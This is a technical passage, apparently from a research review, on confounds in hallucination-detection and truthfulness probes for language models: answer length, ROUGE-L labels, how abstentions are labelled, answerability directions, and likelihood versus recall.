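When the model writes its own answers, the true and false ones no longer differ in authorship, but length can still predict the label. Language models wrote all of RAGTruth's answers, and human annotators marked the unsupported content. Unsupported answers tend to be longer, so word count alone scores 0.702.

Longer answers may be false more often because they make more claims, which is not necessarily a flaw in the dataset. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with two claims would contain an error about 10% of the time, and one with ten claims about 40% of the time. Length would then be a legitimate predictor of error, but a probe that had learned only length could not distinguish a true answer from a false one of the same length.

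Sometimes the grading method introduces the difference in wording or length. Many researchers label answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that match and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that match, the score is $2PR/(P+R)$, and a common rule counts anything below 0.3 as a hallucination. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris". Then $P$ is 1/6 and $R$ is 1, so the answer scores 0.29 and is labeled false even though it is correct, while the one-word answer "Paris" scores 1.

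*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) evaluates detectors of false answers on responses that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote to three sets of factual questions. Replacing ROUGE-L labels with grades from GPT-4o mini, which agreed far better with human annotators, lowered the scores of many detectors. Eigenscore, which uses internal activations but no training labels, fell from 0.873 to 0.669 on Mistral's answers to one set. Simple statistics of answer length performed comparably to much more elaborate detectors, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

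### PARALLAX and its baseline

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) is the broadest comparison of detectors with a text baseline. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B for the full comparison and eleven other models for a smaller one. They classed four datasets as having supplied answers and two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as having model-generated ones. Their text baseline, TxtEmb, scored between 0.69 and 0.98 on the supplied answers.

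The table gives the probes' AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA here is a logistic regression on the last token's activations at one layer. DRIFT, the paper's own probe, averages activations over the response and uses the differences between four upper layers.

| Dataset | TxtEmb | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
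| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | Not given | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that benchmark construction explains much of the field's reported progress, and that supervised probes are the consistent exception. The two probes in the table averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across the twelve models. They report that every method was close to chance on RAGTruth. They also reran DRIFT on HaluEval with answers the model wrote itself, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The rerun removed the difference in authorship but also changed the answers and their labels, so authorship may not explain the whole drop.

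The conclusion about HaluBench is doubtful because the paper describes the dataset's answers as freely generated, but two thirds of them are HaluEval's supplied answers, with the original labels. The paper used 500 examples, and a random sample of that size would include about 335 from HaluEval. The paper also reports inconsistent scores for TxtEmb on HaluBench, 0.77 in a table and about 0.50 in a diagram. The score of 0.91 therefore doesn't show that the probes still work without the confound. The probes of Volodichev and colleagues on length-balanced HaluBench are better evidence for that.

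The baseline itself is also hard to interpret. Hussain and Kantarcioglu define its score for a response $r$ as

$$s(r) = \cos\left(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\mathrm{hal}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\mathrm{ref}})\right),$$

the similarity between the false answer and the reference answer to the same question. The response $r$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Both answers to a question therefore get the same score. If the similarity is 0.1 for one question and 0.4 for another, the true answers score 0.1 and 0.4, and so do the false ones. With both answers to every question in the test set, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, so this formula cannot produce 0.98.

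The published description does not make clear which measure was used. It was probably not the similarity between the response and the reference answer, because a reference answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. That would put the AUROC near 1 on every paired dataset, including TruthfulQA, where the reported AUROC is 0.69. The measure may instead have been a classifier trained on word frequencies.

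Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six surface features of the answer. It scored 0.973 on HaluEval and 0.715 on TruthfulQA, close to TxtEmb's 0.98 and 0.69, and 0.821 on MedHallu, higher than TxtEmb's 0.71. The claim that supplied answers leak their labels is therefore sound for these three datasets, regardless of what TxtEmb computes.

The scores of individual detectors are less reliable. DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main results but 0.89 in a table of follow-up checks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results include a 0.78 and a 0.39. Volodichev and colleagues reached at least 0.855 with probes on RAGTruth's question-answering part, using 3,921 training answers compared with about 400 in PARALLAX. PARALLAX therefore does not show that activations contain no usable signal on RAGTruth.

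### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that simple tricks can pick out correct answers in the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without reading the question. Only one option is correct, so any option that implies another can be ruled out. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" can be ruled out because it implies "water can be turned into wine". Another trick is to choose the option least like the others, because the false options often resemble one another.

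Turner reviewed 256 questions by hand and estimated that a simple decision tree combining the two tricks could reach 79.6% accuracy, against 22.4% for random guessing. This estimate is theoretical and may be slightly too high because of a logical error he later acknowledged. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 66.6% when it applied the tricks without seeing the questions.

In January 2025 Lin, Evans and James Chua released a binary version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer per question, similar in format and length where possible. They found that nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, and inferred that models had probably not been exploiting the extra options. I would be wary of that inference if the scores are not adjusted for guessing, because guessing gets 50% on the new version and far less on the old one.

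The binary version removed the paraphrase clusters but not the differences in style. Namjoo and colleagues measured six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how often it repeats words. A logistic regression on these features distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592, so most of the signal came from negation.

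They then removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, refitting the classifier after each removal, and put back any pair that didn't strengthen the pattern. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528. The procedure kept 78 of 100 pairs in the general "Misconceptions" category, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics. "No" is often the right answer to a question about a superstition, so the procedure removes some legitimate content along with the cue.

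Turner's tricks are for multiple-choice tests and require seeing all the options at once, so a probe that scores one answer at a time cannot use them. The six-feature result does apply to such probes, because the classifier also scores each answer separately, and any information it can use from the text may also be present in the activations.

### What a text-only baseline can establish

A strong text-only baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but it doesn't show whether a given probe uses it. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) predicts the answers to several multiple-choice benchmarks from single words and word pairs, and concludes only that the examples may be solvable without the ability they are meant to test. In PARALLAX, TxtEmb scored 0.89 on the legal dataset while SAPLMA and DRIFT were near chance, and SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, where length nearly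 determines the label. If these figures are right, the probes did not use an easy shortcut.

Comparing a probe's AUROC with the baseline's does not establish whether the probe is valid either. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a detector as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's. The probe in the earlier two-feature calculation would have passed this check easily, even though it ranked every conflict case backwards.

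Namjoo and colleagues ran a more direct test using conflict cases, in which the usual cues are reversed. They had a language model write 131 pairs of answers about misconceptions. In each pair, the false answer is longer and hedged and opens with a negation, while the true answer is a plain positive statement. They then trained logistic regressions on the frozen representations of nine models, using all of binary TruthfulQA, and counted how often each classifier scored the true answer higher than the false one.

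Five of the nine classifiers did worse than chance, and the one on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of pairs. The other four stayed above chance, so the same training data can produce different probes. A language model wrote another 131 pairs under instructions to write naturally and not to shape the answers for or against these cues. The nine classifiers scored between 53% and 68% on those pairs, so machine-written text alone does not explain the failure. Training on the 476 cleaned pairs raised the Llama classifier's score from 26.7% to 45.0%, whereas training on random subsets of the same size gave an average of 24.2%. This is good evidence that some classifiers on activations use surface cues.

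A weak baseline is even less conclusive, because it rules out only the features it uses. The Llama classifier was still below 50% after cleaning, although the six features barely predicted the labels of its training data. A baseline that uses only the answer also misses any cue that depends on the question. For example, if true answers repeated a word from the question and false ones did not, neither word counts nor negations would reveal this difference.

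A more powerful baseline creates the opposite problem, because the score of a model that has learned facts no longer separates style from truth. Namjoo and colleagues cite a result in which Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the answer options alone, reached 83% on the binary version of TruthfulQA. Style may explain some of that score, but many of the answers are complete statements, which a language model can classify as true or false without seeing the question.

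Researchers can also check whether a detector relies on a particular confound, such as length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests a detector that reads internal states by dividing outputs into four groups by length, and reports AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 within the groups. Length differences between the groups cannot produce those scores. However, the longest group runs from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still affect the score within that group. Among the 31 longest outputs, the AUROC was 0.865, with an uncertainty of 0.08. The check also covers only length, so a detector that relied on hedging could pass it.

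## Answer presence, answer type and abstention

Some responses contain no answer, such as "I don't know", "I have no comment" or "The answer is not in the passage", and dataset builders must decide how to label these abstentions. If most of them are in one class, a probe can score well by recognising abstentions, even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

An answer can also be missing from the material the model reads. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia passages, includes plausible questions that the passage does not answer. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2026) gives an example with a passage that places Norman architecture in England after Anglo-Saxon and before Early Gothic. The question is what came after Early Gothic.

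These two kinds of answer presence can vary separately, as a few possible responses to that passage show.

| Question | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| What came before Norman architecture? (in the passage) | "Anglo-Saxon" | "The answer is not in the passage" |
| What came after Early Gothic? (not in the passage) | "Late Gothic" | "The answer is not in the passage" |

The same abstention is false in the first row and true in the second. The answer "Late Gothic" may be historically correct, but the passage does not support it.

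### How labelling rules treat abstentions

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?", the reference answer is "Paris", and the model replies "I am not sure". Four common rules treat this reply differently.

| Rule | Label for "I am not sure" |
|---|---|
| Truthful if it asserts nothing false (TruthfulQA) | True |
| Correct only if it matches the reference (exact match) | False |
| A hallucination only if it contains a false or contradicted claim | Not a hallucination |
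| Leave abstentions out | None |

The question and reply come from the annotation guide in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), which follows the third rule. A researcher who treats "not a hallucination" as the true class therefore groups abstentions with correct answers.

Rules based on word overlap count abstentions as hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues list several papers on detectors that count an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L score passes 0.3 or 0.5. If the reference answer is "Paris", the response "I am not sure" shares no words with it, so it scores 0 and counts as a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues also searched for the ROUGE-L thresholds that agreed best with human labels and found values between 0.03 and 0.07, which a score of 0 still fails.

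For their main experiment, they collected 900 answers from three models to 300 questions. One annotator labelled all of them, and a second labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90.3%. They then had GPT-5-mini label the answers under two criteria. An answer fails reference faithfulness if it makes any claim that the reference does not support, but fails factual correctness only if it makes a claim that contradicts the reference or is false. If the reference for the colour of the sky is "Blue", the answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails the first criterion and passes the second.

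Switching between the criteria changed 29.6% of the labels with a short prompt and 34.2% with a more structured one. Restructuring the prompt while keeping the factual criterion changed only 4.3%. However, these figures do not measure the effect of the rule for abstentions. Both structured prompts give GPT-5-mini the rule that a refusal is not a hallucination, so the 34.2% should come mostly from responses other than refusals.

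Many of the answers that GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged as unfaithful were correct but included extra details. Valjakka and colleagues took 138 answers that both annotators had accepted and cut the elaborations. The share that GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged under the faithfulness criterion fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A probe trained on labels like GPT-5-mini's could learn to detect elaboration.

Their study compares labels, not detectors, so it doesn't show how much changing the rule changes a detector's score. Eigenscore's lower AUROC under better grades is evidence that the rule can affect the score. For abstentions, a short calculation gives the size of the effect.

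### What abstentions add to an AUROC

Suppose that a share $p$ of the true-labelled responses and a share $q$ of the false-labelled ones are abstentions. A detector gives every abstention a score of 1 and every other response a score of 0. In a random pair of one true-labelled and one false-labelled response, the true-labelled one scores higher with probability $p(1-q)$. The two tie with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Since ties count half,

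$$\mathrm{AUROC} = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,pq + (1-p)(1-q)\right] = 0.5 + \frac{p-q}{2}.$$

If 40% of the true-labelled responses are abstentions and none of the false-labelled ones are, the detector's AUROC is 0.70. With shares of 40% and 30%, it is 0.55. The AUROC depends on how unevenly the labelling rule divides abstentions between the two labels, and two of the rules above put them all under one label. TruthfulQA's rule labels them all true, so $q$ is zero. Exact match labels them all false, so $p$ is zero and the AUROC falls below 0.5.

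Most probes would combine abstention with some real signal. Consider a probe whose AUROC is 0.65 among responses that contain an answer and which also ranks every abstention above every answer. With $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0$, the true-labelled response in a random pair is an abstention 40% of the time and always wins. In the other 60% of pairs it wins with probability 0.65. The overall AUROC is

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.65 = 0.79.$$

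The rule determines whether this tendency helps or hurts. In an example with 60 correct answers, 100 wrong ones and 40 abstentions, the rule changes but the responses and scores do not.

| Abstentions count as | Abstention detector | Probe with abstentions on top | Probe with abstentions at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Left out | – | 0.65 | 0.65 |

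Counting abstentions as wrong lowers the first probe's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.46. A new probe fitted under that rule would probably give abstentions the lowest scores and reach an AUROC of 0.75. Each probe would do worse than chance on the other's dataset, although both are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A probe may therefore fail to transfer between two benchmarks because they label abstentions differently. Researchers can check this by computing the AUROC on the answered items alone.

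Leaving out abstentions also biases the sample, because a model does not abstain at random. If it tends to decline questions that are hard for it, the remaining questions are easier than the full set. The 0.65 then applies only to the questions this model answered under this prompt.

### Answer type as a shortcut

The formula works for any property that a response either has or lacks, including the kind of answer. Suppose that a test has 100 questions about a person and 100 about a date, and that the model gets 90% of the first and 30% of the second right. Names make up 90 of the 120 correct answers, or 75%, but only 10 of the 80 wrong ones, or 12.5%. A detector that can only tell names from dates has an AUROC of

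$$0.5 + \frac{0.75 - 0.125}{2} \approx 0.81.$$

Among the names alone, or among the dates alone, its AUROC is 0.5.

The overall score also hides a probe's real ability to separate true from false. About 69% of the pairs in this example compare a name with a date, so performance within each type affects only the other 31%. A probe that ranks all names above all dates would score 0.86 overall if its AUROC within each type were 0.65, and 0.81 if it were at chance within each type.

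Pooling datasets can have the same effect as mixing types. Among the 900 answers studied by Valjakka and colleagues, the annotator marked 72.3% of the answers to HotpotQA questions, which need facts from more than one document, as hallucinations, against about 30% for each of the other two datasets. A detector that recognised only whether a question came from HotpotQA would have an AUROC of about 0.69 on the pooled answers.

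With yes–no questions, a probe can score above chance by detecting the answer word instead of truth. If a researcher pairs every question with both "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" is correct for 60% of the questions, then "Yes" makes up 60% of the true answers and 40% of the false ones. A probe that detects only the word "Yes" would then have an AUROC of 0.60. A last-token probe can easily detect the word because it reads the activation at that word or at the full stop after it. When the researcher supplies the answers, having "Yes" be correct for half the questions and "No" for the other half removes the difference.

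When the model writes its own answers, answer type can still predict correctness even if the questions are balanced. For example, a model that leans towards "Yes" might say "Yes" to 45 of 50 questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and to 35 of 50 whose correct answer is "No". "No" then makes up 15 of the 60 correct answers and 5 of the 40 wrong ones, so a probe that simply scores "No" above "Yes" has an AUROC of 0.56.

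Option letters work the same way. Suppose A is the right option for 40% of four-option questions and each other letter is right for 20%. If the researcher picks the false answer at random from the wrong options, A is the false answer 20% of the time. A probe that only detects A again scores 0.60. Shuffling the options for each question prevents this.

Sometimes false answers are the wrong type for the question. A carelessly built dataset might contain "The atomic number of hydrogen is 1" and "The atomic number of hydrogen is Paris". A probe could reach an AUROC of 1 on such pairs by detecting whether the answer's type fits the question. Azaria and Mitchell avoided this by replacing one atomic number with another. A text-only baseline that uses only the answers may not detect the mismatch, because cities and numbers could be equally common among true and false answers.

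### Directions for answerability

Before a model writes anything, its activations contain information about answerability, meaning whether the passage contains the answer. In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on last-layer activations to predict answerability. According to Lavi and colleagues, this method did well on the dataset it was trained on but generalised inconsistently to others.

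Lavi and colleagues looked for a single direction instead. They gave Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B questions with passages and told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. They read the activations at the fixed tokens that the chat template places between the user's message and the reply. They computed a mass-mean direction from answerable to unanswerable questions at each of these token positions in every layer.

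They added each of these candidate directions to the activations, measured how much more likely the model became to begin its reply with the first token of "unanswerable", and kept the direction with the largest effect.

They then compared this direction with a logistic regression on four datasets. When training and test data came from the same dataset, the logistic regression found about 87% of the unanswerable questions and the direction found about 83%. On the other datasets, these figures fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points for the logistic regression and 7.4 for the direction.

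The share of unanswerable questions found can overstate a detector's performance, because a detector that flags every question finds them all. In Llama, the direction from SQuAD 2.0 found 97.9% of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions. But its macro-average F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 48.6%, so it must have flagged most of the answerable questions too. Choosing a new threshold on labelled MuSiQue examples raised the score to 77.0%, so the direction still ranked the questions fairly well. However, the main comparison does not adjust the logistic regression's threshold in the same way.

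With new thresholds, the directions also had F1 scores of 71% to 79% on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions have no agreed answer, such as philosophical or subjective questions. On CREPE, where questions rest on a false assumption, the directions scored only 59% to 62%. They therefore detect something broader than a missing sentence in a passage, but they do not cover every reason a question has no good answer.

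The directions may partly reflect the model's intention to abstain rather than the content of the passage, but abstention cannot fully explain the results. The selection step makes such directions more likely to be chosen, since it favours directions that change the reply. Adding the chosen direction at the highest strength also made the models abstain on 95.2% of the answerable questions, almost as often as on the unanswerable ones (96.8%). However, on RepLiQA, whose documents were written for the test and do not appear on the web, Llama abstained on only 41.9% of the unanswerable questions when told that it could. The direction still separated the two kinds of question with an F1 score of 96.4%.

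Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the tendency to abstain more directly, using logits, the scores that a model computes for every token it could write next. They took the highest logit among tokens that could begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that could begin an abstention. A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

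Across ten models and three datasets, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs from 0.640 to 0.913, but it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small neural network given the contributions of selected parts of the model, instead of the final margin, raised the average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the network on two datasets they had not used for training, and its decisions were more accurate than the margin's for all twelve models tested. The activations therefore contain information about answerability that the models do not fully use in answering or abstaining.

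This matters for truthfulness probes because wrong answers are often answers to unanswerable questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 of which are answerable from the passage, and gets 40 of those 50 right. Under a rule that requires support from the passage, those 40 answers are labelled true, and the 10 wrong answers to answerable questions and all 50 answers to unanswerable ones are labelled false. A perfect answerability detector would then separate true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.92. It would get the same score if it ran before the model wrote its answers, and it could not identify any of the 10 wrong answers to answerable questions.

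### Recognising an abstention

Researchers have to find abstentions before they can balance or remove them. Many use a list of phrases such as "I don't know". Nguyen and colleagues built their list of opening tokens from replies to 1,000 unanswerable questions, keeping those that matched known patterns and checking them by hand. They acknowledge that the list may miss some forms of abstention. "The" can open both "The context is insufficient" and "The answer is Paris", so any list of first tokens will misclassify one of them. Lavi and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4o mini read each reply and decide whether the model had abstained, but this adds GPT-4o mini's own errors.

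Missed abstentions can leave a confound in data that seem clean. In the earlier example of 40 abstentions, 60 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, a researcher might try to drop the abstentions with a phrase list that finds only 30 of them. If an exact-match grader marks the other 10 as wrong, they make up 9% of the false class and none of the true class. The effect is small in this case, since an abstention detector gets an AUROC of 0.45 where chance is 0.5, but it grows as the list misses more abstentions with unusual phrasings.

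A fixed refusal template causes a different problem. Suppose that a dataset gives four true answers to every question and that one of them is always "I have no comment". A quarter of the true class is then the same sentence, and a probe that detects only that sentence gets an AUROC of 0.625. The sentence always ends on the same token, so its last-token activations will probably be very similar and therefore easy to separate with a linear probe. A probe that learned this template might not classify "It's hard to say" as an abstention, and its score could change if the dataset's makers reworded the template.

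The position of the activation determines what the probe can use. At the last token of the prompt, a probe cannot use the wording of an abstention, although the results above suggest that it can often detect that one is coming. At the last token of the response, the wording has also affected the activation, and so has the point where the response stops. In the data of Valjakka and colleagues, 258 of the 900 answers were cut off at the length limit, including 192 answers to TruthfulQA questions. A probe at the last token would read those answers mid-sentence and many of the others at a full stop.

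### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

Abstaining is sometimes the right response because the model has no basis for an answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes should have a class for such cases. They call a statement true for a model if the model's internal knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and "neither" otherwise. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it would be "neither" for a model that never came across Bissau in training.

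An ordinary truthfulness probe places such a statement on a single scale from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a middle score is ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to read what the model represents.

Their alternative, sAwMIL, combines three linear probes, each of which separates one class from the other two. It also reads every token instead of only the last, in three steps:

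1. A linear classifier treats each statement as a bag of token activations and looks for the tokens that best distinguish one class.
2. The method marks the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only in the part that settles the statement, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It marks all other tokens as negative.
3. A second classifier learns to separate the positive tokens from the negative ones.

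The method then converts the three probes' scores into probabilities. It also applies conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to turn scores into sets of possible labels. If the new data resemble those examples, the set contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The prediction is confident if the set has one label and uncertain if it has several.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested six methods on 16 models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They adapted three existing two-class probes by counting a statement as "neither" whenever conformal prediction did not return exactly one label. These probes still often classified "neither" statements confidently as true or false. The three-class methods did much better, and sAwMIL transferred best to other topics.

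The comparison is uneven because the two-class probes were fitted without any "neither" examples. A plain three-class classifier on the last token did about as well as sAwMIL in this comparison, which suggests that the extra class explains much of the improvement. The two-class probes' failure still matters in practice, since most truthfulness probes are trained the same way.

The "neither" class has its own confound. Researchers rarely know what is missing from a model's training data, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Every "neither" statement therefore contains made-up words, which the true and false statements don't. A probe could separate the classes by detecting unfamiliar strings, even if the model doesn't represent a lack of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that the invented statements need further validation.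 Real statements about obscure places would be a harder test, because a model might not know them even though they look ordinary.

They also conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposites, because the directions of their "true" and "false" probes are not opposite. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each probe also has to exclude a third class, the "neither" statements. Suppose that each activation consisted of two numbers, and that the average was (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 3) for "neither" statements. Truth and falsehood would then be exact opposites. But subtracting the average of the other two classes from each class's average gives (1.5, −1.5) for the "true" probe and (−1.5, −1.5) for the "false" one, and these directions are at right angles. The probes in sAwMIL are not differences of averages, but they also have to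 exclude the third class, so the angle between them does not settle whether models represent truth and falsehood as opposites.

### When an abstention is truthful

Whether an abstention belongs in the true class depends on what it asserts.

| Abstention | What it asserts | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no comment" | Nothing about the subject | Never, by TruthfulQA's standard |
| "I don't know" | The model lacks the answer | When the model has the answer |
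| "The answer is not in the passage" | The passage lacks the answer | When the passage contains it |
| "Nobody knows" | The answer is unknown to everyone | When somebody has found it |

Anyone with the passage can check the third kind, and the fourth is an ordinary claim about the world. The second is harder to label because it concerns the model's own knowledge. If a model can name the capital of France but replies "I don't know", the reply is false, but it would count as truthful under TruthfulQA's rule. Labelling it correctly would require independent evidence that the model knows the answer, for example from its replies to other versions of the question.

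For some questions, abstaining is the only correct response. One version of Valjakka and colleagues' grading prompt covers questions whose reference answer is "Unknown" or a refusal, and it counts any confident and specific claim as a hallucination. An abstention on such a question belongs in the true class because it is the correct answer, as "Paris" is for the capital of France, and not merely because it avoids a false claim.

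Building a probe that predicts when a model should abstain can also be reasonable. For example, someone who runs a system that answers questions from documents may want to stop it from answering questions the documents don't cover. Nguyen and colleagues trained their small network for this purpose. With the network, the model would abstain on 12.7% of answerable questions instead of 32.0%, and the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain rose by 12.2 percentage points to 81.4%. The researchers state that their work does not deal with wrong answers to answerable questions. A system could use such a network to decide whether to answer and a truthfulness probe to check its answers, but the probe would need its own test on responses that contain an answer.

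## The model's likelihood, recall and judgement of its own answers

A language model usually assigns its correct answers a high probability, recalls them instead of guessing, and answers "Yes" when asked whether they are right. These three properties tend to have the same source. If "Paris" and "France" appear together many times in its training text, the model will assign "Paris" a high probability as the capital, connect it with France internally, and endorse it when asked. Labels that separate correct from incorrect answers therefore also separate, less cleanly, likely answers from unlikely ones, recalled answers from guesses, and endorsed answers from rejected ones.

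Editing the text can remove a difference in length, but it does not reliably remove these confounds, because the same answer may be likely for one model and unlikely for another. Researchers have to measure these confounds in the model they are probing.

### Likelihood

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark used plausibility probes to show that activations contain information about truth beyond likelihood. The probes failed on some negated statements because negation can reverse the relation between truth and likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and log probability correlate at 0.85 across the plain city statements and at −0.63 across the negated ones.

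A probe trained only on plain city statements could still rely on likelihood, because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.85 in those statements. The result therefore does not show that a given truth probe ignores likelihood.

Another experiment by Marks and Tegmark suggests that truth and likelihood are hard to separate. They added each probe's direction to the activations while the model judged false translations, and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model calls false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mass-mean direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, not far below the 0.85 for a direction from city statements and their negations. The gap was wider when they pushed true statements towards "FALSE" (0.54 against 0.97). They suggest that the likelihood direction may have worked because truth and likelihood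 correlate strongly on the translations, but they leave the question open.

All of these statements were supplied to the model. When a model writes its own answers, likelihood can still predict which ones are wrong, but how well depends on what caused the error.

### Errors that come from real associations

"Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Errors about obscure people usually don't come from such associations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors caused by association arise in the same way as correct recall, and that probes mostly detect recall.

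In one study, researchers gave models 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They then blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions for the next token changed. They called an error associated if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

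The activations of associated errors resembled those of correct answers. At the last token in layer 25, the average cosine similarity between two examples was about 0.2 within correct answers and within associated errors, but about 0.5 within unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that when little information about the person reaches the last token, the activation mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which many examples share.

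They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activation at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
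| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, without using the model or its answer. For the least popular of three groups of people, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. For the most popular group, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors.

A single overall score would hide the difference between the two columns. Unassociated errors make up 84% of LLaMA's errors, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on those and 0.69 on the rest would score about 0.89 overall (0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69).

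Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect recall and not truthfulness. The score of 0.69 complicates this conclusion because it is clearly above chance, while the scores for probability and page views are not. However, it may reflect something other than correctness. By definition, every associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, so a probe that measured only this dependence could separate some associated errors from correct answers. A probe could also gain by recognising which of the four relations a question is about, unless each class contains the same mix of questions about parents, spouses and birth dates.

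Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to refuse questions it would get wrong. They made two versions, each trained on 1,000 errors of one kind and 1,000 correct answers that the model was supposed to keep. The version trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, while the version trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new prompts of its kind. The first version also refused 28% of the prompts that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those that the original model had answered correctly, so it hardly distinguished associated errors from correct answers.

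### Predicting success from the question alone

Page views predict errors because some questions are harder for a model than others. A probe can pick up this difficulty from the question, before the model answers. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the activation at the last token of the question and computed a mass-mean direction between questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. They fitted it on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

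A comparison classifier received only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models, with both methods trained on TriviaQA.

| Test questions | Question-text classifier | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.759–0.852 | 0.734–0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.583–0.723 | 0.680–0.825 |
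| Countries of cities | 0.663–0.710 | 0.732–0.880 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.558–0.598 | 0.499–0.601 |

The text classifier outperformed the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but the probe transferred better to the other factual questions. Neither worked well on GSM8K. A probe that reads a full answer and scores 0.8 on model-generated answers may have learned only how hard the questions are.

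The examples with extreme scores suggest that a person's fame affects the score. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The highest-scoring wrong answers included the birth year of A. A. Milne, which the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. Questions that the models answered with "I don't know" scored low, below those they attempted and got wrong. Cencerrado and colleagues had labelled these abstentions as incorrect, which may have pulled the direction towards abstention. They also suggest that it could be a direction for confidence.

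A probe that transfers better than a text classifier may still rely on a signal that is not specific to the model. The same questions might be hard for another language model, and that model's activations might reveal this just as well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting each model's correctness from its own activations and from those of other models given the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had little or no advantage.

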